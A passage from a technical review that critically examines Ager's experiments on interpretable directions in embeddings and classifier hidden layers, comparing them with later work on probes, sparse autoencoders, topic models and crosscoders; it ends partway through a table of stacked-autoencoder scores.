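The baseline for places is also uncertain. In his earlier experiments, Ager got 0.531 with single-word directions from a PCA embedding, which is higher than the word-input network's 0.522. Against that baseline, the word-input network would be ahead in only four of the six comparisons.

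The scores for places are imprecise because only about 130 place types, a third of the 391, are used for testing. Suppose ten of them belong to one category, and a tree correctly identifies six of these and makes four false alarms. If it identifies one more, F1 for that category rises from 0.60 to 0.67, which raises the average over nine categories by about 0.007. With cluster directions, the embedding-input network scores 0.002 lower, a smaller difference than this one place type makes.

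20 Newsgroups has about 6,100 test documents, so the word-input network's leads of 0.13 and 0.17 are much too large to come from a few lucky predictions. Ager's settings may even have lowered the network's scores. He used the same number of words and directions for every hidden layer, but several of the baseline scores match results from earlier experiments in which he tuned these numbers for each task.

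The word-input network did worst on films, which Ager attributes to overfitting, because the film vocabulary has 100,000 words and the newsgroup vocabulary only about 51,000. But the places vocabulary also has 100,000 words, with far fewer documents, and there the word-input network did better than the embedding-input network. How the networks handled rare genres may be part of the explanation. Ager let the trees give extra weight to rare classes, which can raise F1, but he lists no such option among the settings he tuned for the networks. This would also help explain why trees using the word-input network's directions scored 0.502 on films, while the network itself scored 0.435.

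On 20 Newsgroups, the tree with cluster directions scored 0.683 and the network scored 0.674. Ager takes this as support for the idea that shallow trees can outperform more complex classifiers. However, the tree replaces only the network's output layer, because it needs the network's activations as input.

### Class labels and raw words

Even the large gain on 20 Newsgroups doesn't show that the word-input network had better features in general. Ager kept the test documents separate, so the network couldn't memorise their classes, but he trained it on the same set of classes that the trees had to predict. Its hidden layer was therefore already organised around those classes, while the unsupervised embedding was learned without class labels.

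As an extreme example, suppose a hidden layer has one node, which is 1 for every horror film and −1 for every other film. The word "basement" occurs in the reviews of 30% of the horror films and 10% of the others. This node is the only feature available to separate films with the word from films without it, so the direction for "basement" points towards the horror films. A depth-one tree that splits on this direction identifies horror films perfectly, with an F1 of 1, although the layer contains no information about basements beyond their link to horror.

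The word-input network also had access to the raw words, so it could give a large weight to a technical term that helped identify a group. An embedding may lose such a term if it occurs in only a few posts.

Ager's other experiments help to separate the effects of the labels and the words. This table repeats the scores for single-word directions and adds those of depth-three trees that split directly on the words' PPMI weights:

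| Features | Class labels used to make them? | Made directly from words? | Films | Places | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI weights | No | Yes | 0.483 | 0.491 | 0.444 |
| Unsupervised embedding | No | No | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.537 |
| Embedding-input network | Yes | No | 0.505 | 0.461 | 0.510 |
| Word-input network | Yes | Yes | 0.502 | 0.522 | 0.665 |

On 20 Newsgroups, neither the labels nor the raw words improved the score on their own, but the network that had both scored much higher than the embedding. The labels may have helped the network use informative words that the embedding had lost. A linear support vector machine trained on the PPMI weights scored 0.613, so a much simpler model can also make good use of the words if it can combine them. On films, the four scores differ by only 0.022, so neither the labels nor the raw words made much difference.

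The PPMI weights are an imperfect control because each feature is a single word, while a direction in a hidden layer can combine thousands of words. An autoencoder trained on the same words without labels, with layers the same size as the word-input network's, would be a better control.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most useful test would be a task the network wasn't trained on. Ager already had the necessary labels. He could have used features from the network trained on film genres to predict plot keywords and age ratings. For places, he could have trained on the Foursquare categories and tested on those from GeoNames or OpenCYC. If the network's features still did better than the embedding, they would be useful beyond the classes in its training data. Worse results would probably mean that training had removed information those classes didn't require.

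We could measure training's contribution as the improvement in score over a network with random weights. Even without training, documents with similar words tend to get similar activations, so many words should still have usable directions. The features of Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders, for example, could get convincing labels even on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

Another control is to shuffle the class labels among the training documents and train the network as usual. Each group keeps the same number of posts, but the labels are no longer related to the text. The network therefore gets the same amount of training without learning to recognise the groups. If its features scored as well as the normal network's, learning to recognise the groups couldn't explain the normal network's score.

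All of these tests need to be repeated with different starting weights and different splits into training and test documents. Ager reports one score per setting, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary by chance. This uncertainty matters more than the choice between the networks for places, where a few documents can reverse a result.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy. A probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising which word has which label.

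Suppose a large probe gets 95% of parts of speech right and 90% of the arbitrary labels, while a small probe gets 94% and 60%. The large probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it could have memorised most of its answers. The small probe's result is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

Ager's limit on tree depth serves the same purpose, because a tree with few splits can't memorise much. But even a shallow tree has many options with 1,000 features to choose from. As a control, we could use arbitrary classes that a tree can learn from the training films and apply to the test films, such as all films whose reviews contain at least one of ten randomly chosen words. If a tree predicted these classes as well as it predicted genres, its score on genres would be weak evidence that the features represent genres in particular. Arbitrary labels for individual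 films wouldn't work as a control, because each film occurs only once and nothing learned from the training films would apply to the test films.

### Good predictions from badly named features

The highest tree score on places, 0.597, came from cluster directions in the word-input network. Ager lists the feature at the top of the tree for each category, along with the places that score highest on it. For Food, that feature is labelled "dolphins", and the highest-scoring places are a football field, a training camp, a strait, a baseball stadium and a continent. The table compares some of these features with those from the unsupervised embedding:

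| Category | Embedding: label | Embedding: highest places | Word-input network: label | Word-input network: highest places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | cuisine | restaurant, Asian restaurant | dolphins | football field, training camp |
| College and university | Ann Arbor, graduation, institute | college, campus | investment | commercial real estate, large construction |
| Nightlife | audience, instrument, musicians | stage, bar | booze, vodka, whiskey, liquor | dive bar, beer garden |
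| Parks and outdoors | cloudscape, solitary, hazy | coast, shore | condos, Venice, entertainment | piano bar, public housing |
| Travel and transport | donkey, Costa Rica, Tanzania | market, desert | Panasonic TZ3 | railroad tunnel, terminal |

Some of these features may be useful for their low scores, since a tree can put a document in a class when its score is below the threshold. The highest-scoring places for "condos, Venice, entertainment" are mostly indoors, so parks and beaches may score lowest. Restaurants may likewise have low scores for "dolphins". Ager shows only the top five places for each feature, so we can't check this.

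The hidden-layer feature for travel is labelled with the name of a camera, but its highest-ranked places are a railroad tunnel, a terminal, an airport tram, a railroad signal and a railroad yard. These places fit the category better than the label does. The camera's name is perhaps associated with them because people often used the camera on journeys. The embedding's feature for travel has a more suggestive label, but its highest-ranked places include a market and a desert, which are poor examples of transport.

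The embedding also has some bad matches. For Arts and Entertainment, its tree first splits on "snack, vegetable, lemon, pepper, vegetables", and the highest-scoring places are restaurants and a market.

The word-input network's tree got the best score even though many of its features look unsuitable. This doesn't fit well with Ager's view, which is that places generally fit the labels of their features and that classification fails when the tree picks an unsuitable one. The "basement" direction suggests how this can happen. Once training has grouped the places by category, an unrelated word that is slightly more or less common in one category can get a direction that separates that category from the others. The tree then gives the right class with a wrong explanation, so anyone who wants readable features has to check their names separately from the score.

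### Labelled examples against sparse autoencoders

Later studies of language models compare directions within the same hidden layer, some found from labelled examples and others by sparse autoencoders trained without labels. This avoids one of the problems in Ager's comparison, where the spaces themselves were trained differently.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of detecting 500 concepts in the hidden layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that included it. The negative examples were ordinary responses from the model under study. The test set also had harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For the concept "Golden Gate Bridge", a text about a dental bridge would be a hard negative. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples.

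They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over two layers of each model:

| Method | Labelled examples used? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear classifier | Yes | 0.940 |
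| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | Yes | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen by its label | No | 0.695 |
| First principal component of the positive examples | Positive examples only | 0.652 |

The score of 0.695 is surprisingly low, because Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the automatic labels of the autoencoders' own units, and an accurately labeled unit should detect the concept in its label. When they chose units using the training examples instead of the labels, the score rose to 0.917, so most of the autoencoder's disadvantage came from the choice of unit. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results at least partly to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract properties.

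The baseline classifier on word counts used no activations, yet it scored within 0.03 of the difference of means. A language model told to write about a concept will often use the same few words, so the test probably makes detection from words easier than it would be in ordinary text.

Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in *AxBench*'s tests of steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations along a direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this, reporting that autoencoders can come close to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. They selected and labelled the units with supervision, so their result, like the detection scores, indicates that the choice of unit matters a great deal. It doesn't show that autoencoders detect concepts better than directions fitted to labelled examples.

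In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of detection, using labels from the start. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder units whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the original activations.

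To imitate choosing a method before seeing the test data, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on separate validation examples for each task and recorded its test score. They did this with and without autoencoder methods among the candidates. With plenty of balanced training data from Gemma-2-9B, an autoencoder method did best on the validation examples for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including the autoencoder methods slightly lowered the average test score.

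The researchers expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for overfitting. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. The autoencoders did not improve the average result in any of these conditions.

The autoencoders often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. A unit for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English test texts but only 0.64 on their French translations. The unit did not activate on the French phrase, so it detected the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

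A weak baseline can also make autoencoders look better than they are. When autoencoders and the competing methods both used only the last token of each text, autoencoders did best on 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoders used each unit's highest activation over the whole text while the competing methods still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the competing methods could also combine information from the whole text.

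Kantamneni and colleagues found a case where a single autoencoder unit had an advantage. They suspected that many sentences in a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English were mislabeled, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, one unit for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, although both had used the original labels. A classifier with only one feature was probably too simple to learn the errors. But logistic regression could also identify suspicious labels, so finding the problem didn't require an autoencoder.

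The units' names were unreliable here too. The best unit for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The best unit for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency had an AUROC of 0.782 and a label about strings of numbers. The Italian unit is probably misnamed, while the Obama unit may simply reflect an accidental pattern in the headlines, but we can't confirm either explanation from the scores alone.

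### Topic models with features in place of words

Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for exploring a collection that has no labels, despite poor results on labelled tasks. Comparing them with topic models is a natural test, since Ager used a topic model as a baseline and topic models describe themes with lists of likely words, which make abstract themes hard to express.

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, fitted topic models to counts of features instead of words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations. They counted a feature each time its activation on a token exceeded the 80th percentile of its nonzero values. Before fitting the topic models, they used a language model to remove features that seemed meaningless or purely grammatical.

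For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, an ordinary topic model found a religious topic and some broad poetic themes. The version that used features also found a religious topic, but its other topics concerned history and race. Zheng and colleagues report that, across eight datasets, their models matched or exceeded the baselines on measures of coherence, and a language model consistently preferred their models' topics in paired comparisons. These results support using features to describe texts, but they depend partly on one language model's judgement of descriptions produced by another.

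Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, used human category labels for evaluation instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on document embeddings and fitted a topic model to the resulting features, with as many topics as there were categories. They then matched the topics to the categories and calculated F1 over all documents, averaging three runs with different random seeds:

| Topic model | 20 Newsgroups | Web of Science | Reuters |
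|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Dirichlet allocation on words | 0.367 | 0.515 | 0.345 |
| Best of five neural topic models | 0.577 | 0.551 | 0.254 |
| Latent Dirichlet allocation on autoencoder features | 0.677 | 0.575 | 0.319 |

On 20 Newsgroups, the features matched the newsgroups much better than words did. Using a modern embedding model doesn't account for the whole gain, because four of the neural topic models used the same embeddings and scored no more than 0.549. On Reuters, however, ordinary word counts did best. Joh and Yu averaged over autoencoder settings from a range that had worked well by the same measure, so the category labels somewhat influenced the scores. The 0.677 isn't comparable with Ager's tree scores, because his trees learned from labelled documents.

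Joh and Yu also measured how prediction and readability change together. They tested each feature's automatic label much as O'Neill and colleagues did, but on 60 documents, half of which activated the feature. A feature passed if the predictions made from its label had an F1 of at least 0.8.

When the limit on active features per document was raised from 8 to 32 in an autoencoder with 2,048 features for 20 Newsgroups, the match between topics and groups improved from 0.56 to 0.66, but the share of features that passed fell from 35.2% to 13.8%. One likely reason is that a higher limit lets more features activate weakly. Weak activations can still help distinguish groups of documents, but they are hard to predict from a short label.

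In their solution, the topic model uses every feature to work out which topics a document contains, but describes each topic using only features whose labels have passed the test. This makes the descriptions more reliable, but they may leave out features that helped assign documents to the topic.

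## What the directions show about a trained classifier

Tree scores measure how useful a layer's directions are for one task, not how training changed the layer. To study that change, Ager compared the words whose directions scored best before and after training. He concluded that feed-forward networks "tend to select and refine features that were already modelled in the input embedding". If so, few words should become separable only through training, and words related to the classes should become easier to separate. He checked the first prediction by comparing the lists of words and the second by comparing their scores.

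### Words that only one space separates well

For the films, Ager scored the 10,000 most frequent words by NDCG in three spaces and kept the best 2,000 in each. He counted a word as unique to a space if neither of the other two lists contained it:

| Space | Unique words | Highest-scoring examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised embedding | 14 | immigrants, flashback, bloated, chapter |
| Embedding-input network | 19 | carry, federal, possessed, faustus |
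| Word-input network | 770 | unlike, efforts, impression, viewed |

From the 19, Ager infers that new directions can't explain why the embedding-input network predicted genres well. But the count leaves out an important group. If training made a word separable in both networks, and the embedding's list lacked it, the word is unique to neither network. Let z be the number of such words, which he doesn't report. Because each list has 2,000 words, the three counts give

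words in the embedding-input network's list but not in the embedding's = 19 + z

words in all three lists = 1,225 − 2z

The second number can't be negative, so z can be anything up to 612, and the embedding-input network may have between 19 and 631 new words. The number is probably towards the low end, because the best-scoring words in the embedding and in this network are nearly the same. Still, both networks learned the same genres, so we would expect to find an effect of training among the uncounted words.

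Different methods applied to the same reviews tend to separate the same words, so even a small number of new words wouldn't show that the network got its features from the embedding. Ager also compared three unsupervised embeddings of the films, none of which was the input to another, and about 1,500 of the best 2,000 words were common to all three.

The best of the 770 words unique to the word-input network are general words that could occur in a review of any film, so they may not be evidence of new features. NDCG may be partly responsible, because it gives common words higher scores even when the ranking is poor. If a word has the same weight in three of four films and a weight of 0 in the other, the worst possible ranking still scores 0.73. If the word occurs in only one of the four, the worst ranking scores 0.43. General words could therefore enter the word-input network's top 2,000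 without any improvement in their own directions if the network separated specific words less well than the embedding did.

The network's remaining 1,230 words are each in at least one of the other lists. We would expect only 400 to 530 by chance, so even a network trained directly on the words agrees considerably with the embedding.

### Why mailing-list words stay separable

The three best-scoring words in the film embedding are "listinfo", "robomod" and "mailing", which come from mailing-list text mixed in with the reviews. They are useless for predicting genre, yet they also top the list for the network that takes the embedding as input. Ager suggested that network features might do well because such words would no longer be separable. This explanation fits only the word-input network, whose list starts with "horror", "westerns" and "documentary".

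We should expect these words to stay separable. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for fright and one that is 1 for films with mailing-list text and −1 for the others. Training triples the weight on fright and leaves the other weight at 1. After tanh, the second coordinate is 0.76 or −0.76, and a boundary at 0 still separates the two groups perfectly. If training cut the second weight to 0.1, the values would be about 0.1 and −0.1, and the same boundary would work. Only a weight of 0 would remove the property, and that would do little to reduce the loss because the output nodes can ignore the coordinate.

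The size of a hidden layer also affects how much information it keeps. The embedding-input network has as many hidden nodes as its input has dimensions, and tanh never turns two different sums into the same value. Unless the weights make some nodes redundant, we could therefore calculate a film's original position exactly from its activations. The layer then keeps all the information in the embedding and can only change how easily a flat boundary can separate the films. The word-input network reduces up to 100,000 word weights to 100 activations, so it must lose a great deal of information.

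A word's rank is also a rough measure of how good its direction is. If training lowered all the words' scores by similar amounts, "listinfo" would stay at the top even though its direction had become worse.

### More specific clusters on the newsgroups

The best evidence for new features comes from the word-input network on 20 Newsgroups. For each group, Ager lists the cluster that the decision tree uses for its first split. These are some of the clusters, shortened where they are long:

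| Newsgroup | Unsupervised embedding | Embedding-input network | Word-input network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer graphics | povray, raytracing | tiff | pbmplus, sgis, sunview, phigs |
| Cryptography | playback, ciphertext, cryptanalysis | rsa | authentication, diffiehellman, publickey |
| Christianity | divorce, sinless, moses | scripture | pastor, baptized, congregation |
| Religion in general | divorce, sinless, moses | scripture | thy, forgiveness, churchs |
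| Macintosh hardware | centris, lciii | quadra | democrats, emissions, helicopters |

The difference is clearest for the two religious groups. In the embedding and in the embedding-input network, the trees for both groups start with the same feature, while the word-input network has a separate feature for each. The Macintosh row is an exception, since political words have nothing to do with computer hardware. The tree may use low scores on that cluster to rule out political posts.

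Ager concludes that access to the words allowed the network to find new properties relevant to the task, but the class labels may have produced these clusters more directly. As with the "basement" direction, once training has brought a newsgroup's posts together, every word typical of that group gets much the same direction, and K-means puts those words in one cluster. Such a cluster need not represent any property besides membership of the group. Ager counted unique words only for the films, so we don't know whether words like "pbmplus" were already separable in the Doc2Vec embedding.

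Grouping can make a layer look more changed than it is, as the film clusters show. In the unsupervised embedding, the tree for adventure films starts with a cluster about animation. In the embedding-input network, it starts with one that contains "adventure", but the tree for animated films starts with a cluster about voices. Ager thinks reorganising the space for adventure films disrupted the direction for animation. However, "animation" has the ninth-best single-word direction in that network, so the layer still represented it well. The change may come from K-means, which starts from randomly chosen centres.

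### Unexplained patterns in two tables

To show that training refines features, Ager lists the film words whose scores changed most. He reads the lists as showing that the embedding-input network made irrelevant words less separable and genre words more separable. Each list has 27 words, and their first letters follow a pattern:

| List | First four words | First letters of all 27 words |
|---|---|---|
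| Largest falls, embedding-input network | zoom, wimpy, wright, yards | v to z |
| Largest falls, word-input network | zoom, zombies, williams, willingly | u to z |
| Largest rises, embedding-input network | allens, animation, adults, arts | a to c, except "listinfo" |
| Largest rises, word-input network | atmosphere, biased, abomination, absent | a to g |

Relevance to genre can't explain this pattern, because it doesn't depend on a word's first letter. Even if a tenth of the 10,000 words began with letters from u to z, the probability that 27 words picked without regard to spelling would all do so would be about 1 in 10²⁷. The genre words that support Ager's reading, such as "adventure", "animation" and "comedies", also come from the start of the alphabet, while "horror" and "romantic" are missing. The words that fell most in the word-input network include "zombies" and "undead", which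 are clearly useful for recognising horror films.

The list of top-scoring newsgroup words contains a similar run. In all three spaces it includes "vol", "volt", "voltage", "volume", "volumes", "voluntary" and "volvo", in that order. Perhaps many words had equal scores and the software listed them alphabetically, or perhaps a program matched scores to the wrong words. The lists don't include the scores, so readers can't check.

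The other pattern is in a table of place types. For each of 14 words that score well in all three spaces, Ager lists the two words with the most similar directions and the five highest-ranked places. The rows for the unsupervised embedding and the word-input network are identical, with all 98 entries in the same order. For "arrival", both list "ticket" and "departure", followed by taxiway, airport tram, airport, aircraft cabin and airport gate. The embedding-input network differs in every row, although it, unlike the word-input network, started from the embedding.

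Ager finds it interesting that a network trained on a bag of words remained so similar to the embedding. Someone may have copied the same rows into the table twice, but nothing in the thesis settles this. The patterns in both tables are unexplained, not proven errors. Until someone repeats the calculations, it is safer to set both tables aside and ask what the other evidence supports:

| Claim | Support without the two tables |
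|---|---|
| The embedding-input network kept the embedding's most separable words, including useless ones | Good: the lists of top-scoring film words show it directly |
| Training added few new film words to that network's list | Partial: the number could be anywhere from 19 to 631 |
| The word-input network formed clusters specific to newsgroups | Good: the first splits of the trees show them, but they may reflect only the class labels |
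| Training made genre words more separable and irrelevant words less so | Weak: the network predicts genres slightly better than a linear classifier on the embedding, which is only indirect evidence |
| The word-input network ranks places almost exactly as the embedding does | None |

The surviving evidence therefore shows that the embedding-input network retained features, but gives little reason to think that it selected or refined them.

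### Separability at different depths

Researchers have measured refinement more directly in other networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer to predict the network's own classes. In ResNet-50, an image classifier built from a series of blocks, the error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth:

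| Where the linear classifier reads the network | Error |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 0.99 |
| After block 1 | 0.94 |
| After block 7 | 0.76 |
| After block 8 | 0.77 |
| After block 13 | 0.51 |
| After block 16 | 0.31 |

The later layers don't contain more information about the class. If Y depends only on X, and Z depends only on Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If X is the correct class, Y the image and Z a hidden layer, the layer can reveal no more about the class than the image does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as a page of code. The page contains at least as much information, but nobody could read it in time to run away. In the same way, deeper layers make the class easier for a linear classifier to read.

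By that standard, any feature a classifier forms was already in its input in some form. The claim that features were "already modelled" in the embedding is therefore informative only if it means that a flat boundary could already separate examples with a feature from examples without it.

Training encourages linear separability only at the last layer, whose activations feed the output nodes. Alain and Bengio describe the rise in separability in earlier layers as a by-product. Some separability doesn't come from training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, linear classifiers misclassified 8% of the test images when given the pixels, but only 2% when given the activations of layers with random weights. This is another reason to compare Ager's networks with untrained copies.

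Separability can also rise with depth in networks that never see the class labels. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) passed scientific abstracts from six fields through 11 language models. At each layer, they fitted a linear support vector machine to separate each of the 15 pairs of fields. Separability increased towards the final layers, although the models had learned only to predict text.

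Separability increased unevenly in the Gemma models, going up and down from layer to layer. Saglam and colleagues attribute this to alternation between layers that use nearby words and layers that use the whole text. Larger models separated the fields better, but they also have more dimensions, which makes any two groups easier to separate. The number of dimensions can't explain the increase with depth, because it is the same in every layer of a model.

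Saglam and colleagues also tested how much the separation depended on specialised vocabulary by masking the rarest words first. Computer science and electrical engineering were no longer fully separable at a masking threshold of only 10%. Most other pairs stayed highly separable up to thresholds of 50% to 60%, so their separation didn't depend on a few technical terms.

### Features that training enhances or suppresses

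In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied what happens to properties that the class labels don't require. They made images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to classify the images by one of these properties. They then tested how accurately a linear classifier could predict each property from the upper layers.

Even the untrained networks made all three properties readable well above chance. Colour was the easiest to read and texture the hardest. Training made the target property easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. It made the other two harder to read, but they remained readable above chance. So these networks did select features, but they didn't completely remove the rest.

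In Ager's network, by contrast, "listinfo" persisted, which may be due to the networks' different designs. In AlexNet, one of the two architectures that Hermann and Lampinen used, irrelevant properties became harder to read from layer to layer, and the last hidden layers had only 29 nodes each. Ager's network has a single hidden layer as wide as its input. Hermann and Lampinen also measured accuracy, which can show a loss that a ranking of words would miss.

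In a second experiment, two properties always occurred together, so either one was enough to predict the class. Colour was easier to read from the trained networks than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture, the same order as before training. When colour and shape were paired, shape was harder to read from some AlexNet layers than before training, even though it predicted the class perfectly. A property can therefore predict a class perfectly and still have a poor direction in the trained network.

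These results support the idea that classifiers tend to use features that are already easy to read. But Hermann and Lampinen also found a case where training created a new direction. They gave a small network two groups of on-off inputs. A linear classifier could read an easy property from one group. The other group held a harder property, an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If the two conditions are a point's coordinates, the property is true at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the true points from the false ones, so the input has no direction for the property.

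In every condition, the hard property matched the class label 90% of the time. When the easy property was a poor guide to the label, the network used the hard property, and a linear classifier could readily decode it from the last hidden layer. When the easy property matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it even though the hard property was more accurate, and a linear classifier could not readily decode the hard property.

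Whether a classifier forms new directions depends partly on how well the directions already in its input separate the classes. A linear classifier on Ager's film embedding predicts genres almost as well as the neural network that takes the embedding as input, so new features were hardly necessary. His result may not apply to tasks where the input separates the classes badly.

### Why class labels can make other properties readable

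Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, give a theoretical reason why training on classes can make underlying properties linearly readable. They assume that every input x comes from a list of factors z, which the network never sees. For a film, these might be its amounts of fright and romance. Each class c has a typical point v_c, and the factors of its members are scattered around that point with a probability proportional to

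exp(κ v_c · z)

Both z and v_c have length 1, and κ determines how tightly the members are clustered around the typical point. A fixed function then turns the factors into the input, and different sets of factors always produce different inputs.

Suppose classes a and b are equally common. Dividing their probabilities gives the true odds that an input belongs to one rather than the other:

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = κ (v_a − v_b) · z

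A standard classifier computes its own odds from its last hidden layer h and the output weights w_a and w_b:

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = (w_a − w_b) · h

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the right-hand sides have to be equal for every input and every pair of classes. If there are enough classes and their typical points are sufficiently spread out, h must be a linear function of z, so every factor has a direction in the hidden layer.

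As an example, ignore the requirement that the vectors have length 1. Suppose the log odds of horror against comedy are 2f, where f is fright, and those of romance against comedy are 2r, where r is the amount of romance. In a network with two hidden nodes, the differences between the output weights might be (1, 1) for horror against comedy and (1, −1) for romance against comedy. The activations then have to satisfy

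h₁ + h₂ = 2f

h₁ − h₂ = 2r

so h is (f + r, f − r). Neither node measures fright, but the direction (1, 1) does. This is one reason to look for directions instead of interpreting individual nodes. The theory doesn't identify which direction is fright, so we still need labels or examples to find it.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data that met their assumptions and on a benchmark with known factors. They also found that linear classifiers could recover approximate measures of such factors from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But the assumptions fit some of Ager's collections better than others. The theory requires each input to belong to exactly one class, which is true of 20 Newsgroups but not of the films, many of which have several genres. It also requires enough classes, and the word-input network for places has only nine output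 nodes. Its predictions therefore depend on only nine weighted sums of its 100 activations, and the loss doesn't directly constrain any other combination.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the members of each class gather around a single point, which makes the log odds linear in the factors from the start. A class that contained both very frightening and very gentle films, but nothing in between, would break this assumption.

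The theory describes a network that predicts the true odds, which vary among the members of a class. But a large network trained on a finite set of examples can get a lower loss on them by giving each correct class a probability close to 1. In the extreme, this can bring all the training examples of a class to almost the same point in the last hidden layer, an effect called neural collapse. A gory slasher and a mild ghost story would then have the same position because both are horror films, and no direction could rank them by gore.

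The theory therefore predicts that differences within a class stay readable, while neural collapse would remove them. Hermann and Lampinen found partial suppression, which is between these extremes. Ager could have checked where his networks fell in this range by ranking only the horror films by "gore" and comparing the ranking with the word's weights in their reviews. If the direction only separated horror films from other genres, the ranking would be no better than chance.

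### Features before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model raises the same question on a larger scale, because training starts from a network that already has many features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) notes that earlier studies suggested that fine-tuning may mostly repurpose existing capabilities, but that there is no conclusive evidence for this.

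The method it examines is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once. For each input, one code z has to reconstruct both sets of activations:

x_base ≈ D_base z

x_tuned ≈ D_tuned z

Each unit has a direction in each model. If its direction in the base model has almost no length, the unit seems to represent something that fine-tuning added. If both directions have substantial length, the models share the feature.

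A crosscoder unit can make a concept seem new in the chat model when the base model already represents it. For example, the base model might represent a polite refusal as a combination of refusal and politeness, while the crosscoder uses a single unit for polite refusals in the chat model. That unit would have no counterpart in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces this problem to the sparsity penalty on the codes, which is the same for both ways of representing the concept.

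*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the opposite bias in crosscoders that allow only a fixed number of active units per input. Shared features consistently use up this limit, so the crosscoder rarely selects features specific to fine-tuning. The method therefore reserves some units for shared features and others for differences between the models, and adds a loss that trains the second group to explain how the activations changed. This makes small changes easier to find, but it also builds the distinction between shared and changed features into the training.

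*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) looks for side effects of fine-tuning and of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. It trains a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of text unrelated to the fine-tuning or the evaluation, and then attributes each feature to the base model, the tuned model or both. One result suggests that features of the base model are gradually suppressed or removed, which is closer to selecting features than to creating new ones.

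None of these studies settles whether fine-tuning mostly adds features or reweights old ones, because the answer depends partly on how the crosscoder divides up the activations. Ager's word lists avoid that problem because the words and their labels stay the same before and after training. However, they still miss any feature that has no word in the reviews.

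## What the directions show about stacked autoencoders

Autoencoders learn without class labels, so labels can't explain why the directions differ from one layer to the next. Ager stacked four denoising autoencoders on the film embedding and concluded that deeper layers represent more abstract properties. Words like "horror" and "comedy" separated the films well in the early layers, while words like "society" and "relationships" did so in the later ones. Ager, Kuzelka and Schockaert had already described the same experiment in *Inducing symbolic rules from entity embeddings using auto-encoders* (2016).

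A broad word can reach the top of a layer's list in two ways. The stack may combine specific features into broader ones, which would be abstraction in the usual sense, or it may merely lose the specific features and keep broad ones that were already in the input.

### Four autoencoders on the film embedding

The input is a 200-dimensional MDS embedding. The first autoencoder's hidden layer also has 200 nodes, and the next three have 100, 50 and 25. Ager trained each autoencoder by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to every coordinate of its input and minimising the mean squared error. Encoders and decoders both use tanh. In early trials, stronger noise seemed to give meaningless directions and weaker noise changed little, so he chose the noise level partly by how the directions looked.

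He fitted directions for the 17,840 nouns and adjectives that occur at least 200 times in the reviews and scored each direction by kappa. He then grouped the directions with Derrac and Schockaert's method, making as many clusters as the layer has dimensions. He chose the cluster centres from the highest-scoring words, considering twice as many words as the layer has dimensions. In every layer, 12,000 directions could then join these clusters.

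### Tree scores after the first autoencoder

Ager used the cluster directions of each layer as features for depth-three trees. These are the F1 scores:

| Layer | Dimensions | Film genres | Plot keywords | Age ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 200 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
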